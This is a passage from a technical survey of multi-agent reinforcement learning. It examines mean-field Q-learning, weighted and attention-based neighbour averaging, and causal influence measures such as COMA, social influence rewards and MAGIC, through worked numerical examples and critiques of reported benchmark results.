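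Yang and colleagues tested MF-Q on the Ising model, a classic model of magnetism. Each of 400 agents on a 20 × 20 grid chooses up or down, and earns more when more of its four neighbours choose the same. The temperature plays the role of the exploration rate. The researchers compared how strongly one direction dominated under MF-Q and in a standard simulation that served as the correct answer. The two curves nearly coincided, and in both, order broke down at a temperature of about 1.2. The reward is linear in the neighbours' actions, so replacing them with their mean loses no information here, and the experiment tests the learning procedure but not the approximation.

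In the battle game, two armies of 64 agents fight on a grid. An agent earns 5 for killing an enemy and 0.2 for hitting one, with small penalties for moving, missing and being hit. Yang and colleagues trained each method against itself for 2,000 rounds, then had the methods fight each other for another 2,000. MF-Q clearly beat independent Q-learning, and the ranking was the same with 8, 144 and 256 agents. But independent Q-learning did far better than MF-AC, although MF-AC had the mean action and independent Q-learning did not. Yang and colleagues suggest that the replay buffer made Q-learning more stable. In this game, the choice of learning algorithm mattered at least as much as the information about neighbours.

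Researchers still use these three games. Li, Wang and Jin (2026), in *Mean-Field Diffuser*, tested methods that learn from recorded games instead of playing. Their own method generates likely future sequences of states and actions, and takes the distribution of the whole population into account. These are the scores with 1,000 agents and recordings of half-trained players, where 0 is random play and 100 is expert play:

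| Method | Treatment of other agents | Ising | Battle | Gaussian Squeeze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Diffuser | Models all agents together | 58.7 | 37.6 | 49.2 |
| Independent Diffuser | Models each agent alone | 74.3 | 49.8 | 46.3 |
| MF-Q, learning from recordings | Mean action | 83.5 | 62.1 | 71.6 |
| Mean-Field Diffuser | Population distribution | 87.9 | 75.8 | 83.5 |

The methods differ in more than their treatment of other agents, so a better test is to remove the population information from Mean-Field Diffuser. Doing so lowered its score by 11.7 points in the Ising model and by 40.8 in Gaussian Squeeze. MF-Q had a slight advantage because MF-Q players produced the recordings, but its score levelled off as the number of agents grew.

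### Noise shrinks but common drift does not

Random variation in the mean action shrinks as the number of neighbours grows, as the earlier example showed. Drift is a different matter, because the neighbours may all change in the same direction. The table shows how much the share choosing one of two actions changes, with standard deviations for the random variation:

| What happens to the neighbours | Effect on the share, 4 neighbours | Effect on the share, 100 neighbours |
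|---|---|---|
| They act at random with probability 0.5 | varies by 0.25 | varies by 0.05 |
| Each probability moves by 0.2, up or down at random | typically shifts by 0.10 | typically shifts by 0.02 |
| Every probability rises by 0.2 | shifts by 0.20 | shifts by 0.20 |

With 4 neighbours, the common shift is smaller than the ordinary step-to-step variation. With 100, it is four times as large as that variation, so a focal agent can detect the shift quickly but still has to adapt to it.

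Agents with the same task often move together, because they learn similar things from similar experience. In the Gaussian Squeeze experiment, all MF-Q agents shared one network, so every update changed all of them at once. *Scalable Neural Incentive Design with Parameterized Mean-Field Approximation* (2025) bounds how far a finite population can stray from its mean-field prediction, and the bound separates the two effects. Some of its terms shrink as 1/√N, but the term for the average distance between the agents' policies and the policy that the prediction assumes doesn't.

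Shocks that affect everyone, such as rain that slows every driver in a city, don't average out either. Carmona and Laurière (2026), in *Mean Field Reinforcement Learning*, note that common sources of randomness can keep even an infinitely large population correlated.

Averaging prevents small changes from adding up. The earlier drift bound is the sum of the other agents' Δs, but the expected mean action can change by at most their average. If each Δ is small and the focal agent's rewards depend smoothly on the mean action, the rewards also barely change. In the earlier narrow-road example, the rewards don't depend smoothly on the mean action, because the expected share of stopped cars rises by only 0.005 while the chance of a clear road falls to 0.61.

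Including the mean action as an input also keeps old estimates valid, much as a centralised critic does. Because the grid game has only one step, going down while no neighbour goes up is worth 2.0 at every stage of training.

In longer games, the value of an action also depends on what the neighbours will do later. Makkar, Unger and colleagues prove in *Towards Scaling Reinforcement Learning to Massive Populations* (2026) that the current summary of a population can't, in general, determine the value of an action. Suppose a driver's daily reward is 10 times the share of cars on the other road, half the cars are there today, and tomorrow's reward is discounted by 0.9. If that share stays the same tomorrow, two days on the driver's road are worth 5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9.5. If every car moves to the driver's road tomorrow, they are worth only 5, even though today's state, action and mean action are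 the same in both cases.

A further weakness of MF-Q is that its published training loop estimates the next state's value using the mean action stored in the old sample. An update on a sample from early training is therefore based on how the neighbours behaved then, even if their behaviour has since changed. MADDPG instead recomputes the other agents' next actions from recent policies.

### Mean-field games and mean-field control

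Subramanian and Mahajan (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning in Stationary Mean-field Games*, write that in mean-field models with very many agents, non-stationarity has "negligible impact on the solution". Ma and colleagues are writing about something different when they say that mean-field reinforcement learning solves the problem of too many joint actions but leaves non-stationarity "largely unresolved".

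Subramanian and Mahajan study mean-field games, in which a very large number of identical agents affect each other only through the distribution of their states. One agent is too small to change that distribution, so if the distribution is fixed, the agent faces an ordinary single-agent problem. An equilibrium is a policy and a distribution such that the policy is the best one for that distribution, and the distribution results when everyone follows the policy. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes the usual way to find an equilibrium, which is to solve the single-agent problem, simulate the population with the new policy, and repeat.

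In mean-field control, a central planner chooses one policy for the whole population and accounts for how it changes the distribution. Pigou's network, a standard traffic example, shows how the planner's solution can differ from the equilibrium. One road always takes 60 minutes, and the other takes 60 minutes times the share of drivers on it. In equilibrium everyone takes the second road, since it is never slower, and every trip lasts 60 minutes. A planner would send half the drivers down each road and cut the average to 45 minutes.

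The claim that non-stationarity becomes negligible is correct for the equilibrium of a mean-field game. Under suitable conditions, if a finite group of n agents plays this equilibrium, an agent can gain only on the order of 1/√n by deviating, so making the group 100 times larger cuts the possible gain to about a tenth. While the agents are learning, however, they all change at once, so their distribution shifts. Zhang and colleagues describe the agent's task in that case as a decision problem that varies over time with the mean field.

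The algorithm of Subramanian and Mahajan avoids much of this drift. It uses a simulator that returns the next state and reward for any distribution, and it runs the population for 200 steps before each change of policy, so the distribution has time to settle. Agents that learn together in a real environment can't pause in this way. A settled distribution also doesn't guarantee a single outcome. In a test with 100 firms investing in product quality, 52% of the learning runs ended near one equilibrium and 42% near another.

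Ma and colleagues support their claim with the different observation that MF-Q does well in training with many agents but fails quickly when the number of agents increases after training. Policies no longer change at that point, so the failure isn't direct evidence of drift. It may only mean that policies learned at a low density of agents don't suit a higher one.

### What the average hides

An average works best when no single neighbour matters much. Suppose a driver sees ten cars, exactly one of which is braking. Driving on gives a reward of −10 if the braking car is directly ahead and 1 otherwise, while braking always gives 0. The mean action is 10% braking in every case. If each car is equally likely to be the one braking, driving on gives 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 10 = −0.1 on average, so a driver who sees only the mean action learns to brake every time and gets 0. A driver who knows which car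 is braking would brake only for the car directly ahead and get 0.9 on average.

Adding the positions of the cars to the state doesn't solve this, because the mean action still doesn't link each action to a position. Ma and colleagues point out that the average can also swing sharply if an agent has only two neighbours, since one neighbour switching to another action changes that action's share by half.

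An average over the whole population also hides local patterns. Wang and colleagues, who studied Q-learners with a shared resource, note that their mean-field equations leave out correlations between nearby agents and the effects of differences in how many neighbours agents have. MF-Q averages only over an agent's neighbours, so it keeps some of that local information.

Makkar and colleagues instead learn the summary from data. In their routing game, a driver has one of 25 pairs of origin and destination and chooses among 16 routes, so a full description of the population contains 400 shares. But delays depend only on the traffic on each of the 56 road segments. A model that learned a small summary predicted rewards better than models with the same number of parameters that did not fully use this structure, and it led to policies closer to equilibrium. Such a summary still counts every car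 on a segment equally, so treating the car directly ahead differently from the other nine requires giving it a larger weight in the average.

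## Weighting neighbours by type, distance or attention

*Adaptive mean field multi-agent reinforcement learning* objects to plain averaging because, in some real settings, only a few neighbours affect an agent's decisions, and to different degrees. A weighted mean action replaces the equal shares 1/n with weights that add up to 1:

ǎ = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ

Hao, Huang and colleagues (2023) prove in *GAT-MF* that the derivation behind MF-Q still works with a weighted average, because deviations from that average cancel when they are given the same weights. But the derivation now assumes that the value of a joint action is an average of pairwise values with exactly those weights, so the approximation is only as good as the weights. Researchers have based the weights on the agents' types, distances and observations, without any claim about cause and effect.

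### A separate average for each type

Ganapathi Subramanian, Poupart and colleagues (2020), in *Multi Type Mean Field Reinforcement Learning*, sort the neighbours into M types, such as teams, and give the Q-function one mean action for each type:

Q(s, a, ā₁, …, ā_M)

The network learns from the rewards how much each type's average matters, so the method itself sets no weights. In the example with ten cars, making the car directly ahead its own type would be enough, because the share of that type that is braking would then be either 0 or 1.

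Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues illustrate the gain from averaging groups of neighbours separately with an agent that spins up or down next to four neighbours, A, B, C and D. The agent loses 2 if it matches both C and D, earns 2 if it matches both A and B but not both C and D, and otherwise gets 0. It should spin up when A and B are up and C and D are down, and spin down when all four are reversed. The mean action is half up and half down in both cases, so MF-Q gives each action the same value in both. If the first case occurs twice as often as the second, MF-Q's value for up settles at (2 + 2 − 2)/3, or about 0.67, and the agent keeps spinning up and loses 2 in a third of rounds. With one average for A and B and another for C and D, it can earn 2 every round.

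The paper also bounds the approximation error by ½Lε, where L is the fastest rate at which the slope of Q can change and ε is the average distance between a neighbour's action and the mean action of its type. In the spinning game, ε is 0.71 with a single average and 0 with two. The proof uses the distance where Taylor's theorem gives the squared distance, so the stated bound can be too low when there are several types whose members act very differently.

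Each added type makes the summary more precise but the Q-function harder to learn. With one type per agent, the formula becomes the full joint-action value. This removes the approximation error, but with hundreds of agents there isn't enough data to train that critic. This conflicts with Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues' claim that extra types add only computation and carry no risk of overfitting.

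If the types aren't known in advance, the method finds them by applying K-means, an algorithm that sorts points into a chosen number of clusters, to the agents' recent actions. The learner therefore has to observe and store those actions. The clusters group agents that behave alike, but these agents don't necessarily have the same influence on the learner. For example, a car braking directly ahead and a car braking three lanes away would probably end up in the same cluster.

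In the main test, four teams of 72 agents fought each other, and each team earned more for killing members of one particular rival team. The team that used separate averages won 60% of 1,000 games against teams trained with MF-Q, MF-AC and independent Q-learning. Four equal teams would win about 25% each. However, each method controlled the same team in every game. The rewards also encouraged the winning team to attack the MF-AC team, whose method had done worst in training. A fairer test with predators and prey rotated the methods between teams, and the agents had to work out the types themselves. The method with separate averages still won the most games, but by a smaller margin, and it was no better than the other methods for the first 600 training episodes.

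### Ignoring agents that are far away

In many systems, an agent influences distant agents only through its neighbours. Qu, Wierman and Li (2019), in *Scalable Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Networked Systems*, use this to show when an agent can ignore everyone beyond a certain distance. One example is a road network where each agent controls the traffic signals on one road. An agent's next state depends only on its own action and the current states of itself and its neighbours. Its policy and reward depend only on its own state and action.

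Now change the states and actions of all agents more than κ links away from the focal agent, and keep everything else the same. Qu and colleagues prove that the focal agent's Q-value changes by at most

c ρ^(κ+1), with c = r̄ / (1 − γ) and ρ = γ

where γ is the discount factor and rewards lie between 0 and r̄. They call this property exponential decay. It holds because influence travels at most one link per step, so a change that far away can't reach the focal agent for at least κ + 1 steps. Until then its rewards are the same, and all later rewards together are worth at most γ^(κ+1) r̄ / (1 − γ).

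The focal agent can therefore learn a truncated Q-function, which takes only the agents within κ links as input. The error stays within the same bound whatever the focal agent assumes about agents farther away. With κ = 0, the method is the same as independent learning.

The argument also limits drift. If an agent more than κ links away changes its policy, the focal agent's Q-values can't move by more than this bound either. But unless the discount is strong, the bound shrinks slowly:

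| Discount factor | Largest error when ignoring agents beyond 3 links | Links needed for an error of at most 1% | Other agents within that range on a square grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6% | 6 | 84 |
| 0.9 | 66% | 43 | 3,784 |
| 0.99 | 96% | 458 | about 420,000 |

The errors are fractions of the largest possible Q-value. With a discount factor of 0.9 or more, the guarantee alone doesn't justify ignoring agents more than a few links away.

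The decay is faster in systems where the effect of the starting point fades quickly. Qu and colleagues show that if the probabilities of each agent's state and action approach their long-run values at a rate μ^t from any starting point, ρ falls from γ to γμ. With γ = 0.99, μ = 0.5 and their other constant set to 1, ignoring agents beyond three links changes the Q-value by at most about 0.24, when the largest possible Q-value is 100.

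The automatic guarantee that influence fades with distance depends on discounting future rewards. If the goal is the average reward over an unlimited time, a late disturbance counts as much as an early one, and it may not fade as it spreads through the network. *Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Networked Systems with Average Reward* (2020) therefore needs an extra condition to prove the decay, although it finds the decay in many randomly generated problems.

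The policies must also be local, as *Scalable spectral representations for multi-agent reinforcement learning in network MDPs* (2024) makes explicit. If drivers follow an app that reports traffic across the whole city, a jam 20 roads away changes their behaviour at once. Distance also does not help when all agents share one resource, because every agent is then one link from every other.

Newer work such as *Causality Meets Locality* (2025) still builds on exponential decay, which bounds how much a distant agent can matter but doesn't rank nearby agents. For example, it doesn't distinguish a road full of traffic from an empty one if both are one link away.

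### Learning the weights with attention

Ma and colleagues describe a 2022 method that uses attention to weight neighbours by correlations within a hand-chosen set of agent attributes. Its agents don't have to exchange information when they act, and it did better than existing methods in simulations with many agents. Ma and colleagues object that a hand-chosen set of attributes is hard to transfer to a new environment. A soldier's health, for example, may matter in a battle game but has no counterpart in traffic.

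Attention is a standard neural-network technique for deciding how much each of several inputs should count. *Qatten* (2020) gives the general formula, which for neighbour k is

wₖ = exp( f(q, vₖ) ) / Σ exp( f(q, vⱼ) )

The sum runs over all neighbours j. The query vector q comes from the focal agent's information, and the key vector vₖ comes from neighbour k's. The function f scores how well the two match, usually by their dot product. The formula turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1, just as the Boltzmann policy turns Q-values into probabilities.

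Suppose the car directly ahead gets a score of 4 and the nine other cars get 0. The car ahead then has a weight of e⁴/(e⁴ + 9), or about 0.86, and each of the others has about 0.016. If the car ahead is the one braking, the weighted share of braking is 0.86. If one of the others is braking instead, it is 0.016, so the driver can now tell the two cases apart.

But unequal weights lose part of the benefit of averaging. If all ten cars brake at random half the time, the braking share has a standard deviation of 0.16 with equal weights and 0.43 with these. The focal agent is also more exposed to drift in the policy of the car ahead. The extra noise and drift are worth accepting if that car is the one that matters, but they bring no benefit if the weights are wrong.

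*Actor-Attention-Critic for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Iqbal and Sha, 2018) had already used attention in centralised critics to pick out the relevant information about other agents. *Weighted mean field reinforcement learning for large-scale UAV swarm confrontation* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) combined attention with the mean-field approach for swarms of drones. Each drone shares its actions and local observations with its neighbours, and attention merges these into one virtual neighbour, so the input stays the same size when drones join or leave. In their own simulator, the method scaled better than the algorithms they compared it with. Ma and colleagues call it Attention-MFQ, and in their battle game it beat plain MF-Q but lost to their causally weighted method.

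#### Thousands of city blocks

In GAT-MF (graph attention mean field), the agents have fixed positions on a graph, and each agent needs its neighbours' state vectors. The method averages the neighbours' states as well as their actions. The score of neighbour k is the dot product of the focal agent's query with k's key, and its weight is that score divided by the sum of all the scores. Without the exponential used in softmax, weights can be negative unless the networks prevent it. For example, scores of 3, 1 and −2 would give weights of 1.5, 0.5 and −1, which are not shares.

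Hao and colleagues first tested GAT-MF on a grid of 100 cells, where each cell is an agent that sends miners to neighbouring cells to find diamonds. Performance dropped sharply when they replaced attention with plain averaging. They then used a simulator built from real data on how people move around Atlanta and Miami, where each city block is an agent and the agents allocate scarce COVID-19 vaccines. GAT-MF beat the best baseline by 42.7% in Atlanta, which had 3,130 blocks, and by 22.9% in Miami, which had 3,555.

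Those two figures don't isolate the effect of attention. None of the baselines learned a useful strategy, and plain averaging, which Hao and colleagues treat as a reduced version of their method, came second in both cities. Much of the gain may therefore come from averaging. In Atlanta, training also took 86% less time than with MAPPO.

### Grouping, sampling and seeing less

Later variants try to account for differences between agents without using a weight for every pair. *Hierarchical Mean-Field Deep Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Multiagent Systems* (2023) divides the population into groups and learns coordination within and between them. *Bi-level Mean Field* (2025) aims to preserve the differences between agents that a single average ignores, while keeping the critic's input small. *Weighted Mean Field Q-Learning for Large Scale Multiagent Systems* (2025) reports better results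 than competing methods at several population sizes, in simulated battles and with fleets of unmanned boats.

Sampling reduces what an agent has to observe. If an agent looks at 25 randomly chosen neighbours, the share of them taking any given action estimates the share in the whole group with a standard error of at most 0.1, however large the group is. But a random sample can miss the one neighbour that matters. A driver who looks at three of ten cars at random will see the one directly ahead only 30% of the time.

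Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Multiagent Reinforcement Learning with Collective Influence Estimation*, do not observe the neighbours. In their example, three robot arms lift a disk together. An arm would have to estimate six numbers to predict the movements of the other two, which have three joints each. Instead, a network uses the state of the disk to estimate their combined effect on it, which takes only two numbers. The estimate stays the same size when more arms join. However, this method requires an object that all the arms act on, and it does not identify which arm caused which effect.

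### Similarity or relevance

Ma and colleagues make two objections to attention. First, Attention-MFQ needs the neighbours' observations, which agents often can't get. Second, an attention score is "essentially a correlation in feature space", so nearby agents may get high weights just because they see much the same things. As evidence, they show that one randomly selected agent in the battle game gave high weights to agents close to it.

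This evidence is weak because it covers a single agent. Nearby agents also often do matter more in a battle, so the pattern fits both explanations. A better test would place a harmless neighbour close by and a dangerous one further away, and compare their weights.

The dot product also doesn't have to measure how similar two agents' observations are, because training determines how the networks turn observations into queries and keys. Suppose the focal agent observes (1, 0) and its two neighbours observe (1, 0) and (0, 1). If the networks pass these numbers on unchanged, the scores are 1 and 0, and the similar neighbour gets the larger weight. If the query network instead swaps its two numbers, the scores are 0 and 1, and the dissimilar neighbour gets the larger weight.

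In GAT-MF, the reward signal trains these networks together with the rest of the system. Hao and colleagues plotted the weights of some agents in the diamond game and found that the agents tended to give more weight to neighbours on cells with more diamonds, so the weights reflected relevance rather than similarity. *Embedded Mean Field Reinforcement Learning for Perimeter-defense Game* (2025) trains its attention weights more directly, by using the weighted states to predict the agent's reward.

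But a neighbour can help to predict the reward without affecting it. Suppose a truck blocks a driver's view of a traffic light, but the driver can see a car that brakes whenever the light is red. That car's braking predicts whether driving on is dangerous, so training on reward would give the car a large weight, even though it has no influence on the driver. If the car learns to brake for other reasons, the prediction fails and the weight is no longer useful. A car braking directly ahead, by contrast, is dangerous whatever its reason for braking.

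## Estimating one agent's causal effect on another

The driver behind the truck could test the visible car's influence by comparing what happens when the car brakes with what happens when it doesn't, keeping the traffic light the same. Driving on is equally dangerous in both cases, so the car has no effect on the driver's reward. But a driver who has learned to brake whenever that car does will behave differently in the two cases, so the car does affect the driver's policy. Whether the car counts as influential therefore depends on whether we compare rewards or policies.

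### Choices behind every estimate

An estimate of influence compares what follows an agent's actual action with what would follow a different one. The designer must choose the replacement, which can be a fixed default such as standing still, an average over the actions the agent usually takes, or a random draw from all available actions. The designer must also choose what to hold fixed. Most methods hold the state and the other agents' actions fixed at that step, and methods that look further ahead let every agent respond afterwards.

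One agent's effect can be measured on another agent's policy or later states, or on the return, which is the total discounted reward. The alternative action was never taken, so its result has to be predicted with a model. This may be the other agent's own policy network, a critic, or a network that predicts the next state. A one-step comparison misses slow effects, but a longer one needs a better model.

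Influence also has a direction, so I(k → j) denotes the effect of agent k on agent j. Summing I(k → j) over all j gives a score for agent k, which a designer can use to reward k for affecting others. Comparing I(k → j) across all k for a fixed focal agent j shows which agents j should attend to. Causal mean-field Q-learning makes this comparison, measuring influence as the effect on the focal agent's policy.

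Agents that earn a reward for influence will learn to exploit any flaw in how the designer measures it. If the estimate only selects neighbours, a flaw can make the focal agent attend to the wrong ones, but it doesn't change what any agent is rewarded for.

### Credit for an agent's own action

In a team that shares one reward, an agent can't tell how much its own action contributed. One remedy is the difference reward, which subtracts what the team would have received if the agent had taken a default action c:

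D = r(s, a, b) − r(s, c, b)

Here a is the agent's actual action and b is the list of the others' actions, which are held fixed. Suppose the two cars in the road game share their total reward, which is 14 if they take separate roads, 10 if both take the main road and 4 if both take the side street. Car A takes the side street and car B takes the main road. A's difference reward is 14 − 10 = 4 if the default action is the main road, and 14 − 14 = 0 if the default is the side street.

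Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, avoid this arbitrary choice by averaging over the agent's own policy π. Their method, COMA, also uses a centralised critic's estimate of the return in place of the immediate reward:

A(s, a, b) = Q(s, a, b) − Σ π(a′) Q(s, a′, b)

The sum runs over all actions a′ the agent could have taken. If A picks each road half the time, its credit for taking the side street is 14 − 12 = 2 when B takes the main road and 4 − 9 = −5 when B also takes the side street. The average COMA subtracts doesn't depend on the agent's action, so it doesn't change the expected gradient.

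It can remove a lot of noise, though. In the earlier example, where 101 agents shared a reward for every agent that chose 1 instead of 0, the others' choices made the gradient estimate very noisy. With a perfect critic, an agent's credit in that game is a − ½ whatever the others do, so every estimate is (a − ½)² = 0.25, which is the true gradient.

COMA's critic takes the other agents' actions as input and outputs a value for each action the agent could take, so computing the agent's credit takes one pass through the network. In StarCraft battles with a narrow field of view, COMA did significantly better on average than other multi-agent actor-critic methods. But the critic's input grows with the number of agents, so it has the same difficulties in large groups as other centralised critics.

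COMA's credit measures how an agent's action affects the whole team, so it doesn't show which teammate the action affected. Park, Lee and Han (2025), in *Focusing Influence Mechanism for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, replace Q with a general function in the same comparison, so the outcome could also be a single neighbour's return. Even then, an effect on return may not matter for any decision. If a neighbour's horn lowers the focal driver's return by 3 on either road, it doesn't change which road is better.

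### Rewarding agents for changing what others do

Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compare policies instead of returns. They give agent k a weighted sum of its ordinary reward and an influence reward:

c = Σ KL( p(aⱼ | aₖ, sⱼ), p(aⱼ | sⱼ) )

The sum runs over the other agents j, and sⱼ is everything that agent j's policy responds to apart from k's action, including j's memory. The second policy in the bracket is an average over the actions a′ that k could have taken:

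p(aⱼ | sⱼ) = Σ p(aⱼ | a′, sⱼ) p(a′ | sⱼ)

Holding sⱼ fixed removes the effect of shared causes. In the crossing example, it removes the effect of the traffic light, so A's influence on B is zero.

Now suppose one car follows another and brakes with probability 0.9 if the leader brakes and 0.1 if it doesn't. The leader's influence depends on how often it brakes:

| Leader brakes | Influence when it brakes | Influence when it doesn't | Average influence |
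|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 10% of the time | 1.24 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| 1% of the time | 1.69 | 0.00 | 0.02 |

The last column is the mutual information between the two cars' actions, which measures how much knowing one action helps predict the other. Jaques and colleagues prove that the influence reward equals this quantity on average. The follower reacts the same way in every row, yet the leader's average influence falls almost to zero as its braking becomes rare. An agent can therefore raise its influence reward just by acting less predictably.

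Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, define a related quantity, empowerment, as the maximum mutual information between an agent's actions and its later observations, over all the ways the agent could act. It therefore doesn't depend on how the agent usually acts. The same maximum for the leader's actions and the follower's is 0.37 in every row.

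The basic influence reward requires agent j to know agent k's action before choosing its own, so the two can't influence each other in the same step. Jaques and colleagues therefore separate the influencers, which act first and receive the reward, from the agents they influence. Two later versions remove this restriction by measuring the effect on the next step. In one, agents earn the reward through messages. In the other, each agent learns to predict the others' next actions, so it needs no access to their policies.

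They tested all three versions with five agents in two games where agents collect apples and are tempted to exploit the group. In Cleanup, apples grow only if some agents clean a river instead of harvesting. In Harvest, apples grow back more slowly when few are left nearby. These are the total rewards of the group at the end of training:

| Method | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Standard actor-critic (A3C) | 89 | 485 |
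| Inequity aversion (earlier method) | 275 | 750 |
| Influence, basic version | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence with a model of other agents | 392 | 588 |

Every version beat the standard learner in both games, but none beat inequity aversion in both. Inequity aversion has an advantage because its agents can see one another's rewards. The influence scores come from the best settings in a random search, with five runs each. The researchers left out Harvest runs in which one agent never learned to collect apples. Such runs score well because fewer agents are depleting the trees.

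In one Cleanup run, the influencer moved only when it was going after an apple, so another agent that couldn't see the apples could tell from this movement that one had appeared. The influencer affected the other agent's policy by giving it information. Comparing policies doesn't distinguish this from a physical effect, such as blocking the other agent's way.

### Choosing whom to listen to

Ding, Huang and Lu (2020), in *Learning Individually Inferred Communication for Multi-Agent Cooperation*, use a similar KL divergence in the other direction. They estimate the effect of agent j on the focal agent i as

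I = KL( P(aᵢ | aⱼ, b), P(aᵢ | b) )

where b is the list of all the other agents' actions, and the observations of all agents stay fixed. Both policies come from a centralised critic. The first is a Boltzmann policy over the focal agent's actions, with j's actual action as an input to the critic. For the second, they apply the Boltzmann formula to all pairs of actions of i and j, and then add up the probabilities over j's actions.

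In the road game with shared rewards and an exploration rate of 1, A would pick each road about half the time if it didn't know B's choice, because either road can be part of the best pair. Once A knows that B is on the main road, it takes the side street 98% of the time, which gives an influence of 0.61. If B is in the side street, the influence is 0.68. The largest possible value here is about 0.7, so B's choice almost determines A's. If B were on the other side of town, the critic's values for A's two roads wouldn't depend on B, and B's influence would be zero. The neighbour with the horn has zero influence for the same reason.

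This measure also averages over the alternative actions differently from the influence reward. Jaques and colleagues weight each action by how often the agent takes it, while the critic's formula gives more weight to actions that can lead to a high team return. A partner that always takes the main road would have no influence under the influence reward, but it would still score 0.61 under the critic's formula.

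The critic is available only during training, so Ding and colleagues use its influence estimates to label training data for a small network. The label is "communicate" if the estimated influence exceeds a threshold. The network learns to predict the label from the focal agent's own observation and the other agent's identity. When the agents act, the focal agent sends requests only to the visible agents that this network selects, and they reply with an encoding of their observations.

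In the main test, seven agents had to cover seven landmarks, and each agent could see only the three nearest agents and landmarks. These are the landmarks covered over 100 test runs:

| Communication | Landmarks covered, out of 7 |
|---|---|
| With agents chosen by influence | 6.13 |
| With randomly chosen agents | 4.79 |
| With every visible agent | 4.69 |
| None (MADDPG) | 4.25 |

Asking everyone was no better than asking at random, so more communication did not help by itself. The test shows that choosing whom to ask helps, but not that the choice requires a causal measure, because it doesn't include a simple rule such as asking the nearest agent.

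The critic's comparison may also be little better than a guess if two agents nearly always move together, because the critic then has few examples of one moving without the other.

### Effects that take several steps

*MAGIC* is one of several methods that use influence as an extra reward in cooperative games. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) developed it partly because earlier estimates of influence covered too short a time. Their closest comparison is SCIC, from *Situation-Dependent Causal Influence-Based Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which rewards agents for the effect they have on others in the current situation but estimates that effect over a single step.

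MAGIC learns a network that predicts the next state from the current state and the joint action. For each agent i, it compares the future after the agent's real action with the futures after 64 randomly chosen alternatives. The other agents' actions stay the same at the first step, and from then on all agents follow their policies in the predicted states. The score is

score = Σ w_h × average distance between teammates' states after h steps

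The average is over teammates and alternatives, the weights w_h add up to 1, and the states include features such as position, speed and health. Suppose an agent steps aside, and its teammate is then 0 units from where it would otherwise have been after one step, 1 unit after two steps and 2 units after three. The one-step score is 0, but the three-step score with equal weights is 1.

Yu and colleagues report average improvements over SCIC of 26.9% on three simple movement tasks and 10.1% on six StarCraft maps. The average win rate in StarCraft rose 7.9 percentage points, from 78.1% to 86.0%. The 26.9% includes a 36.4% gain on a task where the score went from −1.1 to −0.7, so the percentage makes a small change look large. The improvement from 45.4 to 57.6 in a predator-prey task is more substantial.

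Looking further ahead helps only while the predictions are good enough to tell strong effects from weak ones. Yu and colleagues measured this with a score that is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for chance, averaged over three StarCraft maps:

| Steps ahead | Separation of strong and weak effects | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 82.5% |
| 3 | 0.90 | 88.8% |
| 5 | 0.82 | 86.3% |
| 8 | 0.58 | 74.7% |
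| 10 | 0.49 | 68.2% |

The same learner without the influence reward won 75.6% of its games on these maps, so a reward based on a poor estimate of influence was worse than none. The prediction errors were consistently larger after a replaced action than after a real one, by about half at ten steps. We would expect this from a model that learns mainly from actions the agents actually take.

The amount of computation grows with the size of the group. Each training sample requires a prediction for every agent, alternative and step. With 64 alternatives and three steps, that is about 960 predictions for five agents and 96,000 for 500. Yu and colleagues tested at most ten agents in the movement tasks. For larger groups, they suggest estimating the effects for only some of the agents, or only between neighbours.

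### Strong influence can do harm

A large effect can be harmful. Yu and colleagues give the example of a chase in which one predator cuts across another's path, greatly changing its teammate's route and letting the prey escape. Shah and colleagues make the same objection to the social influence reward, which an agent receives for affecting others whether or not anyone benefits.

Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that one agent could influence another in ways that aren't cooperative, although influence increased cooperation in their games. They argue that messages avoid this problem, because a listener trained only on its ordinary reward can ignore messages that don't help it. In support, they found that agents that were influenced more also earned more, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. However, the 100 runs differed in their training settings, and settings that help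 agents learn well could raise both influence and reward. Jaques and colleagues also note that a speaker who meets a listener only once would have less reason to be truthful.

MAGIC instead reduces the influence reward when the team does badly. It computes the team's advantage from the ordinary reward r and a critic V that learns only from ordinary rewards:

A = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

The advantage is positive if the step went better than the critic predicted. MAGIC rescales the advantage by its recent mean and standard deviation, maps it to a number between 0 and 1 with an S-shaped function, and multiplies the influence score by the result. Removing this gate lowered the score in the predator-prey task from 57.6 to 47.3 and the average win rate on three StarCraft maps from 88.8% to 84.4%.

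The gate reduces the reward for harmful influence but never makes it negative. If the team's advantage is one standard deviation below its mean, an agent still receives 27% of the full influence reward. The gate is also the same for the whole team, so it doesn't show whether an agent's influence caused the gain. If one predator catches the prey while another gets in a teammate's way, both receive the bonus.

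Yu and colleagues tested a gate for each agent, based on a comparison of returns much like COMA's. It scored 55.9 in the predator-prey task and won 80.5% of games on one StarCraft map, compared with 57.6 and 83.4% for the shared gate. Those gaps are small relative to the variation between runs. The more precise test of usefulness therefore didn't improve learning, possibly because the critic has to estimate another quantity well.

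### When several agents act together

Replacing one action at a time can give misleading estimates when agents' effects overlap. Suppose two parked cars each block the same road, and clearing it would raise the focal driver's reward by 10. Removing only one car changes nothing, so each car's estimated influence is zero, even though together they reduce the driver's reward by 10.

The Shapley value, a concept from game theory, handles such cases by averaging an agent's contribution over all orders in which the agents could join. The driver loses 10 when the first parked car arrives and nothing more when the second does. Each car is first in half the orders, so its share is 5. The number of orders grows from 120 for five agents to about 3.6 million for ten.

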